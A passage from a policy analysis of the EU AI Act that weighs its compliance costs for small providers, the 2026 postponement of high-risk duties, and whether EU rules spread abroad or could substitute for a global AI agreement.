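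The Commission's impact assessment, in a Council of the EU document, starts from the same figures but excludes some of them from the provider's costs.

| Requirement | Estimated cost | Does the Commission count it for a typical provider? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | Yes |
| Documentation and records | €4,390 | Yes |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Yes |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | No, because the user pays |
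| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 | No, because good companies test anyway |

The three remaining items add up to €10,780. The Commission assumed that companies would do about a third of this work even without a law, which left €6,000 to €7,000. Both exclusions probably make the estimate too low. A company that tests its hiring tool for accuracy may never have checked whether applicants can cheat it with hidden text. The provider, not the user, must also design the tool so that people can oversee it.

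The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) forecast EU-wide compliance costs of €100 million to €500 million by 2025, assuming that 5% to 15% of AI applications are high-risk. Renda and colleagues assumed 10% and estimated €347 million to €726 million for that year. Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, questioned their 10% figure, quoting their admission that the actual share is unknown. In appliedAI's review of 106 business systems, 18% were high-risk and 40% were unclear, so the high-risk share in that sample could have been from 18% to 58%.

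### Where the €31 billion came from

Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, forecast a much higher cost. He predicted that the Act would cost the EU economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%.

CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) explains how Mueller probably arrived at his figure. The study's highest forecasts put EU investment in AI at about €182 billion for 2021 to 2025, and 17% of that is €31 billion. But this calculation applies the full cost to every AI system, including spam filters, and assumes that no company already does any of the work. For high-risk systems alone, with a discount for work companies already do, the study's yearly figures add up to €2.4 billion over the same period. Outside certification of every high-risk system, which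 the final Act does not require, would bring the total to €4.4 billion, so on the study's assumptions Mueller's figure was about seven times too high.

CEPS is less convincing on Mueller's other headline figure, a cost of up to €400,000 for a small business with one high-risk product. It objects that he probably just added a year's maintenance, €71,400, to the highest set-up cost, €330,000. However, the study adds the same costs and gives €401,450 as the upper figure for a company with 100 employees. Tech Monitor reports that Mueller applied the figure to a business with up to 50 employees. That was a mistake, because the study's upper figure for a business of that size is €319,000. Portfolio Adviser also quotes his claim that a business with a turnover of €10 million would lose 40% of its profit. That matches a €400,000 cost for a business with a €1 million profit, but most of the cost is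 one-off.

The rest of the disagreement is about whether to count the cost of a quality management system. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff thought counting it would be "misleading", because most companies that make AI already have such a system. Renda and colleagues found that small companies are less likely to have one, so Mueller was right to include the cost for a start-up. *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?* (Haataja and Bryson, 2021) warns readers to treat the study and the impact assessment as separate sources, because the Commission excluded some categories of cost.

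None of these totals covers all of the Act's economic effects. A UK government evidence paper points out that the CEPS study calculated only compliance costs, and not, for example, how much of those costs companies would pass on to consumers or whether people would trust AI more.

### The bill for a company with 50 employees

Suppose the company behind the warehouse hiring tool has 50 employees, no quality management system and no other high-risk product. Renda and colleagues give costs for a company with 100 employees and scale them down:

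cost = F + V × n/100

F is the fixed part of the cost, V is the part that grows with the workforce, and n is the number of employees. For most items F and V are equal, so halving the workforce reduces the cost by only a quarter. The table applies this to the hiring company, which assesses itself, and to a face recognition company of the same size that needs a notified body.

| Cost | Hiring tool | Face recognition |
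|---|---|---|
| One-off: setting up quality and security management | €86,000–146,000 | €86,000–146,000 |
| One-off: technical file | €7,500–22,500 | €7,500–22,500 |
| One-off: outside assessment | None | €51,000–79,000 |
| Yearly: compliance officer | €62,400 | €62,400 |
| Yearly: outside audit | None | €9,000 |
| **Total in the first year** | **€156,000–231,000** | **€216,000–319,000** |

Testing, data checks and other work on the system itself could add up to €29,000. The hiring company, with a turnover of €10 million, would spend roughly 2% of its turnover in the first year and well under 1% after that. By the same method of estimation, a start-up with ten employees and a turnover of €1 million would still need to spend €130,000 to €185,000, or 13% to 19% of its turnover.

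A company that already has a quality management system would pay much less. For the hiring company, the first-year total would fall to between €99,000 and €114,000. Since such a company would normally employ a compliance officer anyway, the Act itself would add only about €37,000 to €52,000.

The figures for management systems come mainly from one expert on health software at Philips, who based them on medical device rules. Six of the 11 respondents to a workshop survey found them the most realistic. Most experts at the workshop thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists, and the study leaves out legal advice and the sales a company loses while it waits for a certificate. But a company that sells only a hiring tool may need less than a device maker.

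### Whether the Act drives business away

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made the best-known case that regulation is holding Europe back. In his 2024 report for the Commission on European competitiveness, he counted about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. In September 2025 he called for the AI Act's high-risk stage to be "paused until we better understand the drawbacks".

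In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked the Commission for a two-year pause. They complained of unclear and overlapping rules, and wanted the pause to cover general-purpose models too. The industry association CCIA, whose members include large American technology companies, also complains about the Act, citing a study by the law professor Martin Ebers. He attributes many of the Act's provisions to rushed political compromises and finds too little evidence behind the high-risk categories.

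In its impact assessment, the Commission accepted part of the objection. It expected that some providers might invest in uses outside the high-risk list because those would become relatively cheaper. Some companies also told Renda and colleagues that they might avoid regulated AI altogether. But the Commission saw no reason for developers to move abroad, since a foreign company that sells in the EU has the same duties. It was also willing to lose recruitment software that would make a profit only if its provider did not have to prevent discrimination against women.

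There is no good measurement of investment lost to the high-risk duties. Investors may react to a law before it applies, so the lack of data does not prove the effect is zero. But the EU already trailed the United States in using AI before the Act existed. The impact assessment cites a 2019 finding that the share of companies using AI at scale was 16% lower in the EU.

The best-known cases of companies withholding AI products from the EU involve laws other than the AI Act. In June 2024 Apple held back its Apple Intelligence features, citing the Digital Markets Act, which regulates competition on large platforms. That month Meta also paused the European launch of its AI assistant after Ireland's data protection regulator asked it to delay training on Europeans' posts. Both products reached the EU in spring 2025, after the AI Act's first rules had begun to apply.

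Data protection law has also been in force long enough for economists to study it. Draghi's report cites an estimate that the law raised the cost of data for European companies by about 20% compared with American competitors. The estimate supports his general argument about regulation, but it doesn't measure what the AI Act costs. Postponing the AI Act would not have allowed Apple to release its features or Meta to release its assistant, although a company that has to follow several laws may care only about their combined burden.

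### Why the EU postponed the duties

Soon after the company heads published their letter, a Commission spokesman ruled out a pause, but the Commission proposed one in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus. The final law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to start. It gave providers of systems for the uses listed in Annex III another 16 months and makers of regulated products another 12. The company heads had asked for 24 months, and they got no delay for general-purpose models.

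The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) gives the official reasons for the postponement in its recitals. Standards, common specifications and other guidance were late, as was the setting up of national authorities and conformity assessment arrangements. Keeping the original date could have significantly increased costs.

This reasoning is most convincing for face recognition. Without standards, a provider needs a notified body, but DEKRA did not announce that it was the first to be authorised until March 2026. Many companies could have finished a product and had no lawful way to sell it. The provider of a hiring tool could have gone ahead without standards or a notified body, though at greater expense. Lawmakers could have postponed only the duties that depended on missing institutions. That would have protected job applicants sooner but left small companies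 to work out the bias rules alone.

The Commission proposed that the duties could start earlier if it decided that standards and other support were ready. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, so companies can plan. But if the bias standard is late again, the duties will start without it unless lawmakers intervene once more.

### Who pays for the delay

Critics object that the delay rewards those who failed to prepare. Suppose one hiring company appointed a compliance officer in time for August 2026 and its rival did not. Based on the salary used in the study, the rival saves about €83,000 over the 16 months and can spend it on sales. Both companies then have a reason to wait the next time the EU sets a deadline.

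More than 120 civil society groups and trade unions opposed the wider Omnibus package in November 2025, calling it the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history. Much of their criticism concerned changes to data protection rather than the AI Act's dates. The EU's data protection authorities also raised concerns about the postponement in a joint opinion in January 2026.

The delay most affects the people whom AI assesses before the duties apply. If a hiring tool ranks 30,000 applicants a month, it will rank 480,000 during the 16-month delay, and its provider will not have to carry out the Act's bias checks. Discrimination law still protects these applicants, but it does not give them the technical file or the logs that could help them prove their case.

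The exemption for older systems prolongs the delay for some people. A provider that first sells its tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same version to private employers for years without a conformity assessment. Under the original timetable, only tools launched before August 2026 would have qualified. Since a significant change would end the exemption, providers also have a reason to put off major improvements.

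### What smaller companies received

The Omnibus makes compliance simpler for small and medium-sized companies without exempting them. The original Act let only companies with fewer than ten employees simplify parts of their quality management system. The Omnibus extends this to all small and medium-sized companies, as long as they have no partner or linked companies. In the example, setting up the quality management system costs €60,000 to €120,000, so a simplification that halved the work would save €30,000 to €60,000. The Commission must still write the guidelines on what companies can leave out.

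Small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750 employees, can now use the simplified form for technical documentation, and notified bodies must accept it. Their quality management must also be proportionate to their size. They and smaller companies get priority access to any regulatory sandbox the AI Office sets up, where companies develop and test AI under an authority's supervision before they sell it.

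Companies of every size also benefit from a softer rule on staff training. They must take measures to help their staff understand AI, but they do not have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

The requirements on risk, data, human oversight and accuracy remain, even for a start-up with ten employees. The Commission had also wanted to drop the registration of systems that claim the exemption for minor tasks. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that Parliament insisted on keeping a shorter form of registration, and Parliament's version prevailed.

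### Unworkable duties or poor preparation

The official reasons for the delay mostly point to poor preparation. In April 2021 the Commission assumed that many of the standards could be ready within three to four years, but it did not formally request them until May 2023. Many member states were late in naming authorities, and the Commission missed its own deadline for guidelines on high-risk systems. These delays are not evidence that a competent company would be unable to test a hiring tool for bias or keep a technical file.

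But some of the delay may come from the law itself. Drafting the standards would have been easier if lawmakers had settled more of the hard questions first, such as how much bias is acceptable. The long queues for medical device certificates also suggest that outside assessment can cause delays even when the rules are in force.

Small companies could meet the duties and still find them too expensive. The 2021 estimates suggest that this is a real risk for a start-up with ten employees and a much smaller risk for a company with a turnover of €10 million. Authorities could check this by asking the first self-assessed providers what they spent and by counting the small companies that left the market or never entered it.

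Quality management will be an early test because it is the largest one-off cost in the example and its standard has had legal force since October 2026, so companies can start on it now. If many still lack a working quality management system in December 2027, a missing standard will not be the reason.

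## Whether EU law can stand in for a global agreement

A treaty on AI needs the consent of rival governments, whereas the EU can set its own conditions for selling to about 450 million people. If foreign companies met those conditions everywhere, or other governments copied them, EU law could achieve some of a treaty's aims without the negotiation. Some large developers already follow parts of the AI Act voluntarily. But few governments have copied its pre-market check, and the Act does not cover military AI.

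### How the Act reaches a company in Toronto

Suppose a Canadian company with 50 employees sells a tool that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs. Once the high-risk duties apply, the company will need a conformity assessment to sell the tool to an employer in Rotterdam. Sending only the rankings from Canada would not avoid the assessment, because the Act also covers output used in the EU. But the Act does not apply if a warehouse in Toronto uses the tool to assess a French citizen for a job there.

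The Act's reach is less clear if a Canadian employer forwards the rankings to its parent company in Rotterdam without telling the provider. Under Article 2, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act applies if the output "is used in the Union". A recital refers instead to output "intended to be used" there, a difference that *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope* (2024) treats as significant. Under the first wording, the provider could break the law without knowing it.

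EU inspectors cannot search an office in Toronto, so foreign suppliers must appoint a representative in the EU, as Bird & Bird's *European Union Artificial Intelligence Act Guide* explains. Authorities can also order European distributors to stop selling a foreign supplier's tool. Losing European customers is probably a bigger threat than a fine, which the EU might never collect if the supplier ignored it and had no property in Europe.

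Early evidence on foreign model developers is mixed. In August 2026, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* checked whether developers had published the required summaries of their training content and found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. Providers have another year to comply for models released before August 2025, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies had also released newer models.

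### Leave, comply everywhere or make a European version

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) divides a foreign company's choice into two decisions, the first of which is whether the European market is worth the cost. On the 2021 estimates for a company of this size with no quality management system, the Canadian company would pay €156,000 to €231,000 in the first year and €62,400 in each later year, or €406,000 to €481,000 over five years. To justify staying, it would have to earn an average of at least €81,000 to €96,000 a year in profit from Europe, before these costs.

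If it stays, the company decides whether to sell the European version elsewhere too. A simplified form of Siegmann and Anderljung's condition for doing so is:

D + F > L + V

D is the cost of maintaining two versions, and F is the fixed cost of making the second version comply with other countries' rules. L is the revenue that the European version would lose outside Europe, and V is the extra running cost of meeting the EU's requirements there. If D is €100,000 a year, F €20,000, L €50,000 and V €40,000, one version is cheaper, because L + V is €90,000 and D + F is €120,000. If North American employers disliked the European version and L rose to €100,000, two versions would be cheaper, because L + V would be €140,000.

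The company can also decide separately for each duty whether to apply it outside Europe. It might use the same logs and bias test worldwide, because its engineers only have to build them once, but register the tool and sign the declaration only for Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung expected requirements such as record-keeping, risk management and accuracy to spread most easily. A Canadian applicant might then benefit from a fairer tool, but would have no rights under the Act, and the company could drop the bias test in Canada at any time.

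### When EU rules spread

The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this kind of influence in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). It is *de facto* when companies apply EU rules in countries that do not require them, and *de jure* when other governments adopt similar rules. Either can happen without the other. A company may sell the same EU-compliant product worldwide although no other country has changed its law, and a government may copy an EU law that its own companies had ignored.

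Bradford gives five conditions for the effect, and *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* restates them in discussing AI. The table applies these conditions to the hiring tool and to a frontier model.

| Condition | Hiring tool | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| A large market | Met | Met |
| Capacity to write and enforce rules | Doubtful, with standards late and staffing unclear | Partly met, with strong powers but a small safety unit |
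| Stricter rules than elsewhere | Partly met, since New York requires outside audits | Mostly met |
| Demand that changes little in response to the rules | Partly met, since employers can read applications themselves | Mostly met |
| A product that is hard to split by market | Weakly met | Met for training, but not for filters or release dates |

A large market does not by itself make a state a regulatory power. In an interview with Revue Européenne du Droit, Bradford describes being one as a conscious choice that requires a state to build institutions. The EU's late standards are therefore a problem for its influence abroad, as well as a problem at home.

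Providers can easily make a separate EU version of the hiring tool, because they already adapt such software to local languages and employment laws. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* predicted in 2022 that the rules would strongly affect tools built into international online platforms but change many local tools very little. A large recruitment website might use one ranking system for every country, while a small company selling hiring software to Canadian warehouses would have little reason to follow EU rules there.

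A frontier model is much harder to make in separate versions for different markets, because no developer would spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a second one just for Europe. If EU law leads the developer to test the model more thoroughly or protect its parameters better, customers everywhere benefit. However, the developer can use a stricter filter in Europe or release the model in the United States first. The Act is therefore more likely to improve a developer's testing than to delay a dangerous release worldwide.

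### What has happened since the 2022 forecast

Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively predicted both kinds of Brussels effect for parts of the Act. They thought large American technology companies with high-risk systems were particularly likely to apply EU rules outside the EU. They considered the effect plausible for hiring software and other tools for managing workers if customers saw compliance as a sign of quality. Nobody can test these predictions properly until the high-risk duties begin.

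The best early data come from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which analysed disclosures by 2,973 companies. As Hajdari (2026) reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, 47% of the companies that cite the Act have their headquarters outside the EU. This sounds impressive, but only 13% of all the companies had a formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those cited the Act:

2,973 × 0.13 × 0.53 × 0.47 ≈ 96 companies

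Only about 3% of the sample were foreign companies that cited the Act. Many of them may be legally required to follow it, since it covers foreign companies that sell AI in the EU, although Hajdari writes that they have no such obligation. Citing the Act is also much easier than obeying it, so the figures show that foreign companies are taking notice of it, but not that they have changed products outside Europe.

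The forecast for general-purpose models has proved more accurate. The 2021 draft had no special duties for them, but Siegmann and Anderljung thought that lawmakers might add some and that the effects could spread beyond the EU. The EU later added them, and most of the leading American developers signed its Code of Practice. But several of them had safety policies before the Code existed, so it is hard to tell how much of their testing is due to the EU.

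There is also evidence against a growing Brussels effect. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, notes that some American companies have responded to EU digital rules by changing only their European services. The article still predicts that the Act will spread, because running separate AI governance systems for each market may prove too complicated.

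### Laws in other countries

Siegmann and Anderljung expected governments that trade heavily with the EU to copy parts of the Act. So far, few have. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* gives the cost of conformity assessment before launch as one reason. Its claim that start-ups must pay auditors is exaggerated, since most providers of high-risk systems will assess their own systems.

| Place | Position in late 2026 | Check before launch |
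|---|---|---|
| South Korea | In force since January 2026 | The company reviews the risks; outside certification is voluntary |
| Brazil | Bill still in the lower house | Depends on the final text |
| Colorado | Replacement law due on 1 January 2027 | No conformity assessment |
| China | Filing rule in force since August 2023 | A regulator must accept the filing for certain public services |

South Korea's AI Basic Act resembles the EU AI Act in its language about risk and transparency, but it is much milder. CEPA puts its maximum fine at 30 million won, or about €21,000, compared with €15 million or more for a large company that breaches the EU's high-risk duties. *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례* (심, 2026) reports that the government has also prioritised guidance over punishment in the first year. In November, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reported a lawyer's criticism that it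 was still unclear which companies had which duties.

Brazil's bill is closer to the EU model, since it sorts AI systems by risk. The Senate approved it in late 2024, but in June 2026 the president of the lower house postponed the vote until he could reach a deal with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) still listed it as a bill in the lower house in November.

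Colorado passed the closest American equivalent in 2024. The law set duties for high-risk systems, but the state repealed it before it took effect. The replacement drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments but still requires disclosure and record-keeping, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Fines can reach $20,000 per violation. Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers* confirms that the new law covers job applicants, so the Canadian company would have duties there too. A lawsuit by the developer xAI could delay the start date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

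Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links Colorado's retreat partly to the EU's postponement. EU lawmakers agreed on the delay less than two weeks before Colorado's governor signed the new law, so that agreement can hardly have prompted the change. But the Commission had proposed a delay six months earlier, and opponents of AI laws elsewhere could cite that proposal, so postponing rules in one place may also spread doubt about them to others.

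China's rule is stricter in one respect, because it works much like an approval requirement. A company that wants to offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must assess the service's security and file the results with the internet regulator. In practice, the company cannot launch the service until the regulator accepts the filing. A Chinese technical standard sets pass marks, such as acceptable answers to at least 90% of sampled test questions. But many of the questions concern political content, and the rule does not cover models that a company uses only internally.

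Siegmann and Anderljung were right that the US federal government was unlikely to copy the Act. They thought China was more likely to do so, but noted that China was already writing its own rules for AI. Norway is adopting the Act, according to CEPA, but this is weak evidence of the EU's influence because Norway belongs to the European Economic Area and normally adopts the EU's single-market rules.

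### American pressure

The US government has put pressure on Europe over its digital rules. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and chip export limits on countries with digital taxes or regulations that he considered unfair to American companies. In December his administration threatened European service companies with fees and restrictions, and barred a former EU commissioner, Thierry Breton, from entering the United States. These measures mainly concerned digital taxes and laws on online platforms and content, but they also make enforcing the AI Act politically riskier.

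Nagrath (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* that the Act's costs and fines could weaken American companies in competing with China. The Act's text gives European and Chinese companies the same duties, and American companies bear more of the cost mainly because they supply more of Europe's AI. Nagrath's argument would be stronger if the EU enforced the rules against American developers but let Chinese ones ignore them. AIAL's findings on training summaries suggest that this is a real danger.

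The effect of the pressure is hard to judge. The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, but its official reasons were that standards were late and authorities were unprepared. It kept the duties for general-purpose models, which affect the leading American developers most, and has since begun to investigate two of those developers.

The pressure has had mixed results elsewhere. Colorado replaced its law after complaints from the federal government and industry (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*). *Brazil's Big Tech Bill Awaits House Vote* (Mann, 2026) described growing American trade pressure over a separate Brazilian bill on competition between large platforms. The lower house passed that bill two days later and sent it to the Senate (Vilanova, 2026, *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil*). A smaller country that wants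 to copy the AI Act may still decide that the risk to its exports is too high.

### What EU law cannot do, however many countries copy it

If every country copied the AI Act word for word, they would also copy its military exclusion, and no country would have to check its army's AI. South Korea's Basic Act also leaves out defence and security, and the government plans a separate law for them, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026). Such a national law might make military AI safer, but it would not reassure a rival country that cannot inspect the AI.

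EU law also has little reach over models that developers never offer in Europe. The rule about output covers AI systems, but the duties for general-purpose models apply only if the provider places the model on the EU market. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out several readings under which the Act could cover internal use, along with the objections to them. But Article 2 requires some link to the EU, which a Chinese developer that used a model only in its laboratory in Hangzhou would normally lack.

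The Act could weaken the pressure to race among companies that depend on European customers. If two American developers both risk fines for careless testing, each has less reason to fear that the other will get ahead by testing carelessly. But either could leave the European market, so the threat of fines is limited by what that market is worth to them. A developer that expected a much larger reward from winning the race might give up its European sales.

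Rival governments would gain even less reassurance. If the United States and China both adopted the Act's duties for frontier models, each government would read its own developers' safety reports, but neither would have to show them to the other or admit foreign inspectors. Identical laws would do little to create the trust that an assurance game requires if neither side could check how the other enforced them.

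### What EU law can contribute

The EU can give treaty negotiators procedures that companies and officials have already used. For example, its guidelines specify which computing work counts towards a training threshold, and the Code sets out what a safety report must contain. Negotiators could adopt the parts that work and learn from those that don't. The EU's experience suggests that they should not set a start date for the rules before the necessary tests and institutions exist.

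Common technical standards would also help, because governments could compare results if developers everywhere used the same test for hacking ability. Siegmann and Anderljung note that EU product standards have influenced international ones before. 심 reports that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, wants national AI rules to follow international standards and argues that differences between countries discourage investment. AWS would save money if the rules were aligned. But the Commission has already rejected one international AI standard as inadequate for the Act, so a common standard may require either the EU or other countries to compromise.

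Under a mutual recognition agreement, each side accepts assessments by approved organisations on the other side. Article 39 of the Act allows this for countries that have an agreement with the EU. With such an agreement, a qualified laboratory in Seoul could assess face recognition software against the EU's requirements, and a Korean company would not have to find a notified body in Europe. If the agreement worked both ways, a European laboratory could do the same for Korean requirements. Each side would need to trust the other's assessors, but their laws would not have to be identical.

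The same trust would be useful under a treaty, especially one that certified countries instead of companies. But mutual recognition would hardly affect the hiring tool, because the Canadian company does its own assessment and there is no outside certificate to recognise. It would not help with the release of frontier models either, since the Act requires no certificate for them.

Mutual recognition can also end for reasons unrelated to safety. In May 2021 the EU stopped recognising new Swiss certificates for medical devices after talks on its wider relationship with Switzerland collapsed. Swiss manufacturers then had to appoint representatives in the EU.
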